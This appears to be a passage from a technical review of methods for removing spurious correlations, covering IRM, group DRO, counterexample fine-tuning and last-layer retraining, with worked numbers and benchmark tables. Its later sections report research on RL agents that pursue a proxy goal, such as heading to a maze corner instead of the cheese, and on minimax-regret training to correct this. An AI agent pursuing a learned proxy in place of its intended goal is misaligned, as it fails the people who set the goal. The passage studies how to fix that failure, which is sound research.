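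$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

In words, the features must allow a single classifier to be the best one in every context. Checking this exactly would mean training a new classifier for each context at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let $\Phi$ produce the final score, multiply it by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalise the network if a different $w$ would lower the loss in some context:

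$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2.$$

The pooled classifier for Coloured MNIST has weights of 1.10 on shape and 1.73 on colour. Its loss would fall if $w$ were slightly smaller in the 80% context, where it is overconfident, and slightly larger in the 90% context. The two slopes are $+0.058$ and $-0.058$, and their squares sum to 0.0067. For the shape classifier, both slopes are zero.

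The pooled classifier has the lower total loss, 0.71 compared with 1.12, so the shape classifier is preferred only if $\lambda$ is above about 62. Among rules that treat the two labels alike, the only other one with no penalty gives every image a score of zero. Its loss is higher than the shape classifier's, so a large enough $\lambda$ selects the shape classifier.

In the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on test images where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 17.1%, and a network given only grey images reached 73.0%. IRM and ordinary training used the same images, but IRM also used labels identifying each image's context. IRM's accuracy on the training contexts was 70.8%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training, because it discarded colour, which was useful in those contexts.

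Risk extrapolation, which Lin and colleagues count among IRM's variants, compares the losses themselves:

$$\min_f \sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

The pooled classifier's loss is 0.42 in the 80% context and 0.29 in the 90% context, while the shape classifier's loss is 0.56 in both. Any weight on colour makes the losses in the two contexts unequal, so a large $\beta$ also produces the shape classifier.

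Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, measures instability more directly. It trains an extra classifier for each context on the same features and penalises how much these classifiers reduce the loss compared with the shared one. They would reduce it by 0.009 and 0.011 using colour alone, and not at all using shape alone.

### Worst-case training depends on the groups

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains for the worst case instead:

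$$\min_f \max_g R^g(f).$$

The method's effect depends on how the data is divided into groups. Suppose the groups are the two contexts. A classifier that relies on colour always has a higher loss in the 80% context, so the method finds the best classifier for that context, with weights of 1.10 on shape and 1.39 on colour. That classifier still predicts from colour whenever shape and colour disagree.

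Now suppose the groups are the four combinations of label and colour. Any weight on colour lowers the loss where colour is right and raises it where colour is wrong. The highest loss is therefore smallest when the weight is zero. This calculation gives the following accuracies:

| Training method | Weight on colour | 80% context | 90% context | Colour right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
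| ERM on pooled data | 1.73 | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Group DRO, contexts as groups | 1.39 | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Group DRO, label and colour as groups | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| IRM or risk extrapolation, large penalty | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Arjovsky and colleagues prove the general point behind the second row, which is that, under mild conditions, a solution to worst-case training over contexts also satisfies the condition for minimising some weighted average of the losses in those contexts. Such training prepares a model for mixtures of the contexts it has seen, but not for a new context where the proxy is much less reliable than in any of them.

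Grouping examples by label and colour does prepare it, but those group labels also identify every counterexample. When label and colour are completely correlated, two of the four groups are empty, so their losses can't influence training.

Another method looks for features whose values are equally common in every context, ignoring the labels. This method can't reject colour in Coloured MNIST, where half the digits are red and half are green in both contexts. It can also reject a core feature. If one hospital sees more enlarged hearts than another, the method rejects heart size, even though the diagnosis should depend on it.

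### What has to change and what has to stay the same

These methods identify a feature as a proxy when its link to the answer changes between contexts. If colour were right 85% of the time in both contexts, the classifier trained on the pooled data would satisfy IRM. A hospital tag that is equally misleading at every hospital in the training data would not be removed, for the same reason.

The core feature's link to the answer must also stay the same across contexts, because these methods select whichever feature is stable. Suppose careful annotators labelled one context and careless ones the other, so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first and 75% in the second. If colour agrees 85% of the time in both, colour is the stable feature and IRM selects it.

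How people divide the data into contexts therefore matters. If someone sorts the pooled digits by colour, a shape that indicates the label $+1$ is right 94% of the time among images whose colour also indicates $+1$, and 35% of the time among the rest. Shape would look highly unstable because colour depends on the label. Peters and colleagues show that dividing the data by something the label can't affect, such as an event that preceded it, keeps their guarantee against false causes. Dividing one dataset at random also keeps the guarantee, but it doesn't help remove a proxy because both halves follow the same distribution.

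Each context also needs enough data to reveal the change. With 100 examples in each, the difference between 80% and 90% is only about twice its standard error, and with 1,000 it is about six times. If colour were right 84% of the time in one context and 86% in the other, the difference would take about 2,500 examples per context to reach two standard errors.

### How many contexts are enough?

Two contexts were enough for the digits because there was only one proxy to remove. With more proxies, changes in one can offset changes in another, so a mixture of them can look stable. Each new context adds another condition that such a mixture has to meet.

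Arjovsky and colleagues prove how many contexts are enough when both the features and the classifier are linear. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the learned representation keeps $r$ of them, the number of contexts must be greater than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}.$$

For ten dimensions, this means at least 20 contexts if the representation keeps one dimension and at least eight if it keeps five. The contexts must also differ in sufficiently independent ways. A rule that is stable across the training contexts is then stable across all the others the theorem covers.

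*Invariant Risk Minimization* calls this requirement on the number of contexts pessimistic. In one of its experiments, each input contained twenty numbers, ten that were causes of the answer and ten that were effects of it. The formula requires at least 13 contexts for a representation that keeps ten dimensions, yet with three contexts IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction in all eight versions of the task. These were simulations with a known stable rule, so they show that a few contexts can be enough, but not how often a few are enough in real data.

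They were unable to prove a similar theorem for neural networks. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) likewise describes IRM's main guarantee as limited to linear representations and classifiers. One difficulty is that the penalty is computed only on the training inputs. A linear rule with no weight on colour ignores colour everywhere, but a network can use shape on every training image and colour on images unlike any of them. The penalty would be zero for both the rule and the network.

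A second difficulty is that a network can memorise its training examples. If it gives every example a margin of 10, it has almost no loss in any context, and changing $w$ would hardly lower that loss. IRM's penalty and the variance of the losses are then both close to zero, whichever features the network uses. Lin and colleagues cite reports that IRM is less effective in large networks, and a later analysis that attributes this largely to overfitting. They mention limiting how many connections the network can use, or reweighting the examples, as remedies.

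The developer also has to choose $\lambda$. On validation data from the same two contexts, the pooled classifier is right 85% of the time and the shape classifier 75%, so choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy would mean setting it to zero. Testing on a held-out context can reveal the mistake, but only if the proxy is much less reliable there. In a context where colour is right 80% of the time, the colour classifier would still be more accurate than the shape classifier.

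### When another hospital's data add a proxy

Adding contexts can also do harm if the developer simply pools their data. Suppose half of the patients in hospital A's archive have pneumonia, and a sign in the lungs indicates the right diagnosis 75% of the time. A classifier trained on that archive learns to follow the sign. The developer then adds an equally large archive from hospital B, whose scanner prints a tag on every image. The sign is just as reliable there, but only 10% of patients have pneumonia.

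Within each archive, the tag carries no information, since either all images have it or none do, but in the pooled data it indicates a healthy patient. The best classifier gives the sign a weight of 1.10 and subtracts 2.20 from the score of every image with the tag. It therefore calls all of hospital B's patients healthy, which is right 90% of the time. At a new clinic with the same scanner, where half of the patients are ill, it would miss every ill patient. The classifier trained only on hospital A's images would have been right 75% of the time there, as long as the unfamiliar tag didn't affect it.

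*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* attributes proxies of this kind to selection bias, because the combined dataset isn't a random sample of the world. The COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues examined were an extreme case.

Applying IRM to the two archives wouldn't solve this, because the sign itself would look unstable. When the sign indicates pneumonia, the patient is ill 75% of the time at hospital A but only 25% of the time at hospital B, where the disease is much rarer. If each archive is balanced so that half of its patients are ill, the sign is right 75% of the time in both, and the tag no longer predicts illness. Balancing requires only the diagnoses and a record of which hospital each image came from, but doing it by deletion would discard 800 of every 1,000 images from hospital B.

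### Moving the reward in an agent's training levels

For an agent, different sets of game levels can serve as contexts. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels did much to correct the agent's goal, and that moving it in a larger share helped further.

They also tested smaller changes in a maze game, where a mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged that region in steps. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Cheese just beside the corner is only weak evidence against going to the corner, because an agent that goes there still ends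 up close to the cheese.

These experiments required the researchers to know what to move. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a form of training that finds the useful levels without being told the proxy. Regret is the difference between the best reward that any agent could expect in a level and the reward that this agent can expect:

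$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's way of acting, $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected reward. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training minimises the agent's regret on the levels where it is highest.

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 less reward than the best possible agent. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce that agent. But its regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets, can be close to 1 on levels where it ignores cheese it could have reached, however rare those levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within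 0.01 of the best expected reward on any mix of the available levels.

Regret is a better criterion than low reward for choosing training levels. Every agent scores zero in a maze where walls surround the cheese, so training on the levels with the lowest reward could concentrate on mazes from which the agent learns nothing. Choosing levels with high regret excludes these mazes, because their regret is also zero.

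The levels in this method correspond to the groups in group DRO, not to the contexts. A programme can concentrate on levels where the proxy always fails. If it could only choose between two fixed mixtures of levels in which going to the corner usually worked, it would have the same weakness as worst-case training over the two contexts of coloured digits.

### How well the search for such levels works

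In practice, a programme has to estimate the agent's regret and find the levels where it is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such programmes. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL also makes random changes to the levels it has kept and checks whether the new versions have high estimated regret.

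Each programme used one of two estimates. The practical one subtracts the agent's latest reward in a level from its highest reward there so far. The other uses an exact solution of the level, which is available for these small mazes but not for most real tasks.

The researchers used three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Training levels in that game usually had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. Test levels had ten keys and three chests. The share of training levels that separated the proxy from the goal ranged from zero to 10%, and the researchers also tested 100% for comparison.

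With a fixed mix of levels, ordinary training learned the right goal only once such levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

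The practical estimate was less reliable. In the key game, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. High scores are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the highest recorded reward can be far below the best possible one. The agent's estimated regret is then small in the levels where it should be large.

If none of the original levels separated the proxy from the goal, the methods usually had nothing to select. ACCEL could still learn the right goal if its random changes could create levels that did, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. This comes close to correcting a proxy without anyone naming it, even when the proxy is completely correlated with the goal in the original levels.

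However, each level that the search finds or creates is a counterexample, because its reward shows that going to the corner was wrong. The method can produce new counterexamples easily because the reward in these games is a rule that a computer can apply to any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is also reliable in unusual levels, and they warn that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. If people provided the rewards, the search could select the situations for them to judge, but they would still have to judge them correctly.

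## How much does a real counterexample buy, compared with the substitutes?

Most experiments so far gave each method a different kind of evidence, and often a different amount. To measure how much a counterexample helps, researchers have to correct the same model with equal amounts of different kinds of evidence. Only a few experiments come close to this.

### Fifty extra images

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, then continued training it with a faint 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of every automobile picture. To measure how much the network relied on the patch, they added it to 9,000 test pictures of other things. This changed the network's answer for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% before the patched training. After that training, the network recognised only 48.3% of automobiles.

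They then corrected copies of this network with 10, 50 or 200 extra images of one of three kinds:

- **Counterexamples.** About half were other objects with the patch and their true labels, and the rest were automobiles without it.
- **Matched images.** These were the same pictures with the same labels, but none had the patch.
- **Random images.** These were an ordinary sample of the same size.

Every correction took five passes, and each pass also included 5,000 replayed training images. The table shows the drop in reliance on the patch, in percentage points.

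| Extra images | Counterexamples | Matched images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

The matched images are clean data, and using twenty times as many of them gave no additional benefit. The two-feature model predicts this, since an absent feature receives no gradient. The drop of eight or nine points in both control columns hardly depends on the number of images, so it probably comes from the replayed images or another part of the procedure.

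With 50 images, of which only about 25 had the patch, counterexamples beat the matched images by 14.6 points and did better in all five independently trained networks. Reliance on the patch fell to about 10.1%, and accuracy on automobiles rose to 80.5%. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on automobiles for the matched images, so some of the gain may come from the automobiles without the patch. The same corrections did no evident harm to networks that had never seen the patch.

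This correction was easier than most for two reasons. The network had learned to recognise automobiles before the patch appeared, so it only had to recover a feature it already had. The researchers had also added the patch themselves, so they didn't have to discover the proxy. The figure of 50 images leaves out that effort, which could be most of the work when the proxy is unknown.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that it matters where new evidence comes from, although the error there was a misjudged region, not a proxy. A program searched a simulated five-dimensional space for the best design. The analysis covered 19 runs in which, after 332 noisy observations, the program rated a broad region, A, above a narrower and better one, B. Adding ten accurate observations from random places corrected none of these runs, while adding five from around B corrected all 19. Random X-rays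 could fail in the same way. If 1% of a clinic's images break the link between view and diagnosis, ten random images have only about a 10% chance of including a counterexample.

### Training on labels or choosing with them

*Diversify and Disambiguate* compares three ways to use the same number of labelled target examples, from 4 to 128, on the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA: adding them all to the ordinary training data as counterexamples, using them to choose between DivDis's two heads, and using them to retrain the last layer (deep feature reweighting).

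If $h(x)$ stands for the frozen features, last-layer retraining fits new weights $w$ and $b$ by minimising

$$\sum_{i \in B} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w^\top h(x_i) + b)}\right).$$

The set $B$ contains equally many examples of every combination of answer and proxy value. In the two-feature model, the smallest such set has four examples: $(a, b)$ and $(a, -b)$ with the answer $+1$, and $(-a, -b)$ and $(-a, b)$ with the answer $-1$. If the weights start at zero, the first training step is a multiple of $(a, 0)$, because the examples' contributions to the proxy's weight cancel. They also cancel at every later step, so the proxy's weight stays at zero.

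Retraining only the last layer needs fewer examples than retraining the whole network because the last layer has far fewer weights. But the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. Waterbirds has 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, so a balanced set can have at most 224 pictures. According to the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the method also works less well on pictures the network has already trained on.

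In the comparison, last-layer retraining needed far fewer labels than adding counterexamples to the training data. DivDis needed even fewer, and did better with 4 labels than either of the other methods did with 128. Even 128 counterexamples would make up only 2.7% of the enlarged Waterbirds training set.

Choosing between finished classifiers takes few labels. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2H - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

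random labels are enough to pick the best of $H$ heads with probability $1 - \delta$, if its accuracy exceeds the next best by $\Delta$. For two heads, a gap of 50 points and 95% confidence, that is about 35 labels, however large the network is. With a gap of 10 points, it is almost 900.

All three methods had the same number of labels, but only DivDis also used a set of unlabelled target inputs. The result shows that labels are more useful once unlabelled inputs have narrowed the choice to two rules, one of them good, but not that four labels would be enough without those inputs.

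### Why a few counterexamples can be wasted

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give two reasons why simply adding counterexamples to the training data can help little. First, the other examples dilute them, so 50 counterexamples in a dataset of 5,000 have a weight of only 1% in the average loss. Second, a large network can memorise them, as even Puli and colleagues' small linear classifier did.

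The two-feature model suggests that dilution matters less for a model that already fits its training data. With weights $(1, 2)$, an ordinary example has a margin $m$ of 5, so its training step is multiplied by $1/(1+e^m) \approx 0.0067$. The counterexample $(1, -2)$ has a margin of $-3$ and a multiplier of 0.95, so it has about 140 times the influence. Fifty counterexamples would at first outweigh the other 4,950 examples. Their influence fades once the model fits them, so memorisation is the more serious problem.

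Chew and Wang's remedy is for active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples that people label. They keep the newly labelled examples separate from the old ones and minimise

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big).$$

The second term is the loss on the new examples after a training step on the old ones. It favours networks in which learning from the old examples also helps with the new ones, and a step that strengthens the proxy doesn't help with counterexamples. Later rounds build on the objective from earlier rounds. The largest reported gains in accuracy on minority groups are 29.9% on Waterbirds and 24.0% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

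### Contexts and edits at a fixed budget

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares training with data from several contexts to training with a named proxy, on a version of Coloured MNIST. IRM used the contexts. Another method used the colours, training the network against an adversary so that its features would not reveal them. Each method had the same number of training examples. The table gives off-distribution accuracy.

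| Method | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colour removed from the images | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Adversary against colour | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |

Naming the proxy helped most when an exact edit could remove it. With 500 examples, the adversary beat IRM by about as much as results varied between runs, which is little evidence that it is better. More data of the same kind raised ERM's accuracy by 21 points, more than any method added at either dataset size. But this version of the task must be easier than usual, since ERM usually scores below 25% on Coloured MNIST.

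For edits, the choice of what to change can matter as much as the number. In the Waterbirds task with two proxies, Alavi found that random edits from the available list raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 76.3%. With the same budget, the edits PEEL selected raised it to 98.2%. Selection didn't help in a language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on all 12 kinds of rewriting gave 64.7% on a test built to defeat superficial rules, compared with 62.4% for PEEL's selection and 59.0% for ERM.

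The *Reproducibility study* tested CFKD, two versions of ClArC, group DRO and last-layer retraining on the same small datasets, with a strong correlation in both the training and validation data. CFKD improved accuracy most consistently, but it relies on a teacher's judgements as well as the data, and Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, helped develop it. For the methods that need group labels, the study tried both true labels and labels from SpRAy's clusters. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups. The validation data contained too few counterexamples to choose a method's settings reliably.

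### Why accuracies from different papers can't be ranked

The same method can get quite different scores on the same benchmark in different papers. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 84.6% in the EIIL paper, 86.3% in Alavi's experiments, 90.6% in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and 91.4% in the JTT paper. ERM varies even more, from 60.3% in the EIIL paper to 80.3% in the ShortcutProbe paper. A new method that scores 88% could therefore look better or worse than group DRO, depending on which paper's figure is used.

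Networks, data splits and training lengths differ between papers, and so does the information used to choose settings. *Diversify and Disambiguate* sets its own worst-group accuracy beside the figures from the JTT paper:

| Benchmark | How the settings were chosen | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | By worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | By average accuracy | 62.5% | 81.0% |
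| CelebA | By worst-group accuracy | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA | By average accuracy | 40.6% | 55.0% |

JTT performs best on both benchmarks when group labels are available for choosing the settings, and DivDis does when they aren't. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) takes its baseline figures from the original publications, but for Coloured MNIST it chooses its own settings on images set aside from the test set. Colour usually predicts the wrong label in those images, so most of them are counterexamples.

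Benchmarks with the same name can also be different tasks. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports 93% accuracy on colourless images, so it must use a version of Coloured MNIST with fewer wrong labels than the usual one, where shape alone predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time.

### What each kind of evidence requires

For these reasons, the table below compares requirements and failures instead of accuracies.

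| Evidence | What someone must supply | Main assumption | Works under complete correlation? | Reaches unsuspected proxies? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked counterexamples | Training data that contain some, and usually group labels for validation | The network learns the proxy first | No | Yes, if the network learns them first | Strengthens wrong labels, or removes the core feature |
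| A named proxy | Its name, and examples or a readable feature of it | The network represents it separately from the core feature | Sometimes, if the network learned the core feature elsewhere | Only if inspecting the network reveals them | The proxy survives in other features or returns under other prompts |
| Generated edits | An editor and a validator | Edits change the proxy and keep the answer | Yes, in some tests | Yes, if the editor can change them | The edit leaves the proxy in place or damages the core feature |
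| Approved examples | Correct examples without the proxy | Features absent from them are unnecessary | Yes for distillation, unclear for pruning | Yes, if the examples happen to lack them | Removes rare but genuine signs |
| Unlabelled inputs | Inputs on which the rules disagree, then a few labels or a human choice | One of the rules found uses the core feature | Yes | Yes | No head learns the core feature |
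| Several contexts | Labelled data with a record of each example's source | Only the proxy's link to the answer changes | Not if it is complete in every context | Yes, if their link changes | A large network fits every context and hides the change |
| Labelled counterexamples | Correctly labelled examples that contradict the proxy | Training gives them enough influence | Yes, because they end it | Only those the examples contradict | The network memorises them |

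A hospital that has bought a classifier and has only clean images can expect little from fine-tuning on them. Pruning is a better option if the hospital has access to the network's weights and can keep the loss of accuracy on clean images small. If heatmaps suggest that the classifier relies on a particular tag, the hospital can paste that tag onto images with other diagnoses. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 25 such pictures did more to remove the proxy than 200 clean ones did.

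Several hospitals that share data should record where each image came from and balance the diagnoses within each hospital before combining them. If they suspect a proxy that is in their records, such as the view, they can count how often it occurs with each diagnosis. Any hospital where the proxy doesn't always match the diagnosis has labelled counterexamples, which may be enough for last-layer retraining. IRM and similar methods are more useful when nobody can name the proxy. In either case, the hospitals should keep one site out of training for testing, preferably one with unusual practices.

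Before an agent enters a new setting, its developers can let it explore there or in a simulation without rewards. They can look for situations in which the goals it may have learned would lead to different actions, and ask a person to judge a few of them. The search experiment suggests that judging random situations might not help at all. If a program can calculate the correct reward even in unusual situations, the developers can instead train the agent on the levels where its regret is highest. If nobody can judge and no program can calculate the reward, the agent can only be cautious where the known goals conflict.
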